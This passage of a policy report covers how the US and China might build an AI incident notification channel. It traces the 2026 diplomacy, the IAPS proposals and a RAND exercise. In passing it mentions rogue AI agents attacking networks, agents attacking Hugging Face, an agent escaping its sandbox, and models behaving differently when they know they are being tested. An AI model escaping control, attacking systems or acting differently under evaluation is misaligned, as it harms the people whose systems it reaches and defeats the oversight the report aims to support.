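The computing budget needs particular attention because it can change a test's result. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit. A company could agree to a supervised test and then set a small budget to make its model look harmless, or attract attention with a budget that no criminal could afford. The inspector can deal with both problems by testing at several budgets.

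Even a successful repeat can't establish what happened in the original incident, and the model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. The inspector also needs access to the model. OpenAI would have to make its locked-away research model available again before anyone could repeat the Hugging Face attack. Under the order of June 12, a Norwegian inspector could not have used Mythos 5 even in Anthropic's office.

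## Can the United States and China warn each other and be believed?

The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's inspectors test their best models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises the two governments to leave access to American models out of their AI talks. A government that received a warning from the other would therefore have to decide whether to believe it, perhaps within hours, based on what the sender chose to include and what the receiver could find in its own networks. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such warnings.

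### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Before 2026 the two governments had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, a former US official now at the Brookings Institution, a Washington policy institute, calls the meeting "shambolic" in the institute's *From Geneva* (2026), because the sides arrived with different expectations for the agenda and results. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests why their expectations differed. The American team, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the dialogue as specialized work on risk. China seems to have treated it more as a way to steady the wider relationship, as it had with climate talks.

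Two years passed without another meeting. Then President Trump visited Beijing, and on May 19, 2026, China's foreign ministry said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on a government dialogue about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described narrower talks, which he expected within four to eight weeks, on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

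On September 20, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that a day later Beijing still hadn't said whether it accepted the proposal.

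After their Washington summit, the United States and China announced that they had agreed, at least in principle, to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which match closely. Both also announce a dialogue, with the next exchange due "in November" in the Chinese text and "by November" in the American one. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

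The two governments' statements differ most clearly on what to call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement calls it AI. The difference is trivial in itself, but it means the White House made a claim about China that China's own statement doesn't support, on a subject that wasn't secret.

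The record is less clear after the summit. On September 28, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, whether the new arrangement mostly reflected American thinking. Guo answered that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the US through the government dialogue, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He did not mention the incident channel in the answer Sputnik reported.

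On October 3, Brown reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) that Bessent "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would agree, even though both governments had announced an agreement a week earlier. Bessent may have recorded the interview before the summit, or the leaders may have agreed on the idea and left the procedure for later. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents. But Phoenix Television, a Hong Kong broadcaster, reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) that he expressed hope in the speech that the two countries would build one.

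Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi wanted the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He didn't mention a working incident channel in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

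No public evidence through late November shows that the channel was operating, though the two governments could be testing it privately. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the channel as something the governments had agreed to in September.

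### Why it matters whose agent it is

An exercise by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, shows what such a channel would be for. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which rogue AI agents had launched a worldwide cyberattack. Participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss the options and recommend a response.

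The players favored very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue agent or somebody else, and those responses were incompatible. Retaliating against China, for example, would make it much harder to get China's help in shutting down a rogue agent. The players therefore wanted to identify the attacker quickly. Many also thought that current US capabilities were insufficient and that a rogue agent might have spread too far for any effective response. They asked for faster analysis of AI and cyber evidence, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

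None of RAND's key findings is about contacting Beijing. But if a Chinese developer had lost control of the agents, a message from Beijing admitting this and listing the network addresses the agents were using would have helped answer the question the players cared about most. The exercise can't show whether real officials would have believed such a message. It also can't show whether Beijing would have sent one, because the players represented only the American side.

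### Calls that nobody answered

The two governments already have a hotline between Beijing and Washington and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. Elmgren and Koh think neither suits an AI incident. The Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two days in July, so a call requested when that attack began would have connected at about the time it ended.

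Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline may also go unanswered, as they did in two earlier crises. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government said it had hit the wrong building because of targeting errors and outdated maps, an explanation many people in China have never believed. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The Belgrade case closely resembles an AI incident because one government had to convince the other that what looked like an attack was a mistake.

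The Defense Telephone Link went unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in 2023. China hadn't formally suspended the link, but it canceled several other military talks over Pelosi's visit, which Elmgren and Koh believe made the link effectively unusable.

Officials who don't answer a call may be afraid to say anything before their leaders have settled on a position, especially if they don't understand the subject. The people who staff the existing lines lack the expertise to judge how serious an AI incident is, and the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures. A duty officer who hears that an agent has "escaped its sandbox" may not know whether to alert a general or a network engineer.

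### What IAPS proposes

Elmgren and Koh, of the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), published their provisional proposal after the May summit. They propose a deliberately limited channel for passing technical facts about urgent AI incidents between the two governments. Neither government would have to use it or promise anything else.

They define an AI incident more narrowly than most of the laws and proposals in earlier sections. A malfunction, a security breach, misuse or surprising behavior by an AI system counts only if it threatens people's lives or property and governments have to respond quickly and on a large scale. Gradual problems, such as a model's declining performance, don't qualify. The channel would cover shared risks, such as a terrorist group misusing a model, a thief stealing its weights, or a developer losing control of it. The two governments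 would handle clearly hostile acts by a state outside this channel.

Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to host the channel because they expect political shocks to disrupt military contacts more easily than civilian ones. The State Department, which already runs the US end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center that exchanges messages with Moscow about nuclear forces, could lead on the American side. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main contact with frontier developers, would supply the technical knowledge. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. A notice would then not have to go up the political chain before reaching someone who understands it.

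Finding the right offices may be harder than this suggests. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, many American agencies have some part in frontier AI, but none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions, let alone diplomacy about the risks. It describes a similar problem in China. Until the two governments settle these responsibilities at home, they will struggle to tell each other whom to call.

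The proposal also excludes attribution, which RAND's players wanted above all. This is less of a conflict if the rule bars only accusations. A government could then still say "This is our agent, and it is using these addresses", which is a fact about its own system. It probably couldn't report a loss of control without saying something similar. When nobody knows whose agent is responsible, both sides could still share the traces they have found. The rule would exclude a message like Anthropic's 2025 accusation against a Chinese state group, but such a message would probably start an argument anyway.

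A second IAPS report, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would put a standing dialogue around the notification procedure. The dialogue would have four jobs:

- develop shared definitions and categories of AI incidents;
- exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and domestic rules;
- set up the procedure for notifications;
- review incidents together afterwards.

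A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. Unlike the first proposal, this one gives the military a substantial role, and it would adapt existing defense channels to cover military AI in the physical world.

Godek and Elmgren's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The maritime talks are a mixed precedent, though. They didn't prevent the Hainan collision, although the two militaries used them to discuss it a few months later. China canceled a round in 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the talks resumed only in 2024. An AI dialogue on this model might work well in ordinary years but stop during a crisis over Taiwan,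 when a misread accident would be most dangerous.

### Building a record from small incidents

Most of the incidents of 2026, certainly including the Medicare breach, wouldn't have justified an emergency notice under IAPS's definition. If the two sides used the channel only for emergencies, it might go unused for years, and the first real warning would come from strangers. Elmgren and Koh therefore want regular exchanges when nothing is wrong. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy similarly want Washington and Beijing to develop a "habit of talking" (*Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

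Routine messages let staff find out whether the line works, who answers at night and what the other side means by "contained". They also give the receiver a record to judge later messages against.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese official thinks the American office is equally likely to be reliable or careless, and that the details check out in 95% of a reliable office's notices and 60% of a careless one's. Each notice that checks out multiplies the odds that the office is reliable by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. After three such notices, the official should be about 80% confident that the office is reliable, and after ten, about 99%.

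A record of accurate routine notices shows that the office sending them is competent, but it doesn't show that the government would be honest when it mattered. A government planning one big lie would also send accurate notices about small things so that the lie would be believed. Such a government is about as likely to send a routine notice as an honest one is, so each notice is little evidence of honesty. A notice that embarrasses its sender is somewhat better evidence.

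The record can also show how much the sender leaves out. If Chinese organizations discovered 12 break-ins by American agents on their own, and the American office had already reported nine of them, the official would know that the office reports about three quarters of the cases China can see. The office might report a smaller share of the cases China can't see, but the official would still know more than a single message could reveal.

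Under the New START nuclear treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their missiles and bombers before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Even then, Russia said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under an older agreement. This suggests that countries can keep exchanging some notices even when relations are terrible. But New START also had on-site inspections, and both countries had satellites. A voluntary AI channel would have no inspectors and no equivalent of satellites, so the receiver could check fewer of the notices.

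### Could a warning be a trick?

If intruders working from American servers entered the systems of several Chinese power companies, the US government might tell China that a developer had lost control of an AI agent. But it would have good reason to send the same message if it had launched the attack on purpose. An attacker could use a channel for reporting accidents to make a false explanation look respectable, and this might delay retaliation just long enough for the attack to succeed.

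The best reply is to include information in the warning that would let China stop the attack if there is one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Chinese official thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If Washington would claim an accident 90% of the time when it was one and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the claim alone raises the official's estimate of an accident only to 60%. Now suppose the notice also lists every address and login the agent is using, and the Chinese companies find that blocking them ends the intrusion. If Washington would send such a list 70% of the time after an accident and 10% of the time during an attack, the estimate rises to about 91%. An attacker could still give up one intrusion to protect another, so the companies should keep looking after the first one ends.

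American officials would have the same doubts about a message from Beijing, and China's late and incomplete reports about SARS and COVID-19 wouldn't help.

A warning can also reveal secrets, such as what a model can do, which safeguards failed or how the sender detected the problem. If an AI agent has escaped control, the sender can limit what it reveals by sharing only network addresses. This doesn't work when describing the danger means revealing the secret. It is hard to imagine Washington giving Beijing the classified warning about weak encryption that it gave Britain. Both governments may therefore withhold the warnings that would matter most to a rival.

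Some American skeptics expect Beijing to demand concessions for taking part. Elmgren and Koh concede that China has done so before joining earlier arrangements. Their main safeguard is that both governments should see roughly equal risk to themselves, so that neither thinks it is doing the other a favor. It also helps that the proposal requires little of either government, since neither can demand much in return for agreeing to hear about attacks on its own hospitals. Washington has tried to keep AI and trade separate by leaving chip export controls out of the September proposal. But Bessent negotiates both with China, sometimes in the same meeting, which makes it easy to suggest exchanging concessions on one for concessions on the other.

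The usual suspicion in China is that American warnings prepare the ground for more restrictions. Asia Times reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI, and predicted it would tighten its controls further. They had some grounds for this. In June, Bessent had said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers. After the meeting, Bessent called American AI leadership the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

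The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new restrictions, so talks are still possible, but the restrictions affect which warnings Beijing is likely to believe. If Washington warns that a Chinese open-weight model is dangerous, Chinese officials will expect sanctions to follow. They would probably find it easier to believe a warning that an American model had escaped its developer's control, because that gives Washington no obvious excuse to punish Chinese companies.

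A warning of the second kind can still work if the recipient can check it. Brown reports that Bessent mentioned an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Bessent said this was one of the things that made the Chinese realize how powerful the technology was. That is only his account of what they think, but Chinese officials could confirm the leak by comparing the data with their own files, without having to trust Bessent or Anthropic.

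### How Chinese officials and scholars describe the risks

Chinese leaders have described some of the same dangers. According to Elmgren and Koh, Xi has called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and has singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. In a July 2026 speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Xi made safety one of four main themes and called on countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

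*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) quotes that speech and makes one of the clearest Chinese arguments for an incident channel. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao mainly worries that one country's technical failure, such as a false alarm or an unintended cyberattack, will look hostile to the other, which may have little time or information to tell the difference. RAND's players faced a similar problem.

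Xiao proposes starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and letting the arrangement become more formal over time. Xiao also describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand the most advanced models but governments have the authority to manage a crisis. If only diplomats staffed a contact point, they would have to find an expert before they could answer, so Xiao wants regular links between the experts and the officials.

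The article criticizes Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating China's progress as a threat, and Beijing for not publicly setting out what it wants from the dialogue, which leaves the United States to write much of the agenda. Xiao also asks both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. An American skeptic could call that a concession, though a modest one. However, Xiao repeats the poorly supported story that a Chinese model helped contain the Hugging Face attack, so even a careful advocate of cooperation may work from a different version of the facts.

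A scholar surnamed Teng, quoted by China Daily, rejects the idea that China would be giving something up by cooperating. Teng compares AI to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow competed fiercely but worked together to reduce nuclear risks, and says that cooperation "is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection". China Daily is state-run, which suggests that the authorities are willing to tolerate this argument, though it is not necessarily policy.

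Other official voices are more hostile. Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in ChinaTalk, cites a Chinese state media article that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. He says earlier talks between the two countries turned into "energetic airings of grievances". The two governments may also mean different things by an AI threat. Brown reports that Beijing worries about AI weakening the Communist Party's control over information, and that China's spy chief warned in September about "cognitive" warfare. IAPS's definition requires danger to life or property, which would exclude most such complaints from the channel, but Chinese negotiators may want to include them.

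Some Americans have heard more encouraging things in private. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren traveled to China shortly before the May summit to talk about losing control of AI, and came back convinced there was a basis for structured talks (*Ahead of Beijing*, 2026). Elmgren also coauthored both IAPS proposals, so their account isn't independent support for those proposals.

### Seven years of unofficial talks

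Xiao's center and Brookings have been talking about AI and national security since 2019. This is a Track II dialogue, in which experts and former officials meet without speaking for their governments. David Edelman, one of the American participants, says in the Brookings interview that the talks have been based on "mutual interest" and never on mutual trust. Unlike official AI talks, they continued through some of the worst years of US-China relations.

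According to Tech Policy Press, the dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the Geneva meeting in 2024, and in 2026 it contributed to a Brookings report on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors. Helping to prepare the meeting was a modest achievement, given how the meeting went. The report may be more useful, because misuse by terrorists and criminals is what both governments seem most willing to discuss, and an incident form needs agreed categories.

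Edelman thinks deniability is one of the strengths of Track II dialogues. Experts can try out an idea, and a government that dislikes it can walk away without having rejected anything. For the same reason, a Track II dialogue can't deliver a warning. If a Chinese professor called an American one to say that an AI agent was loose, the American would still have to persuade an official that the professor knew something and was allowed to say it. Participants can, however, learn to recognize each other's voices and know which questions to ask, and some may later work in government.

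Hass concludes from Geneva that diplomats should agree on the agenda and the expected results before they meet. For the incident channel, that means naming the two offices, writing the form for the first message and sending a test message. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
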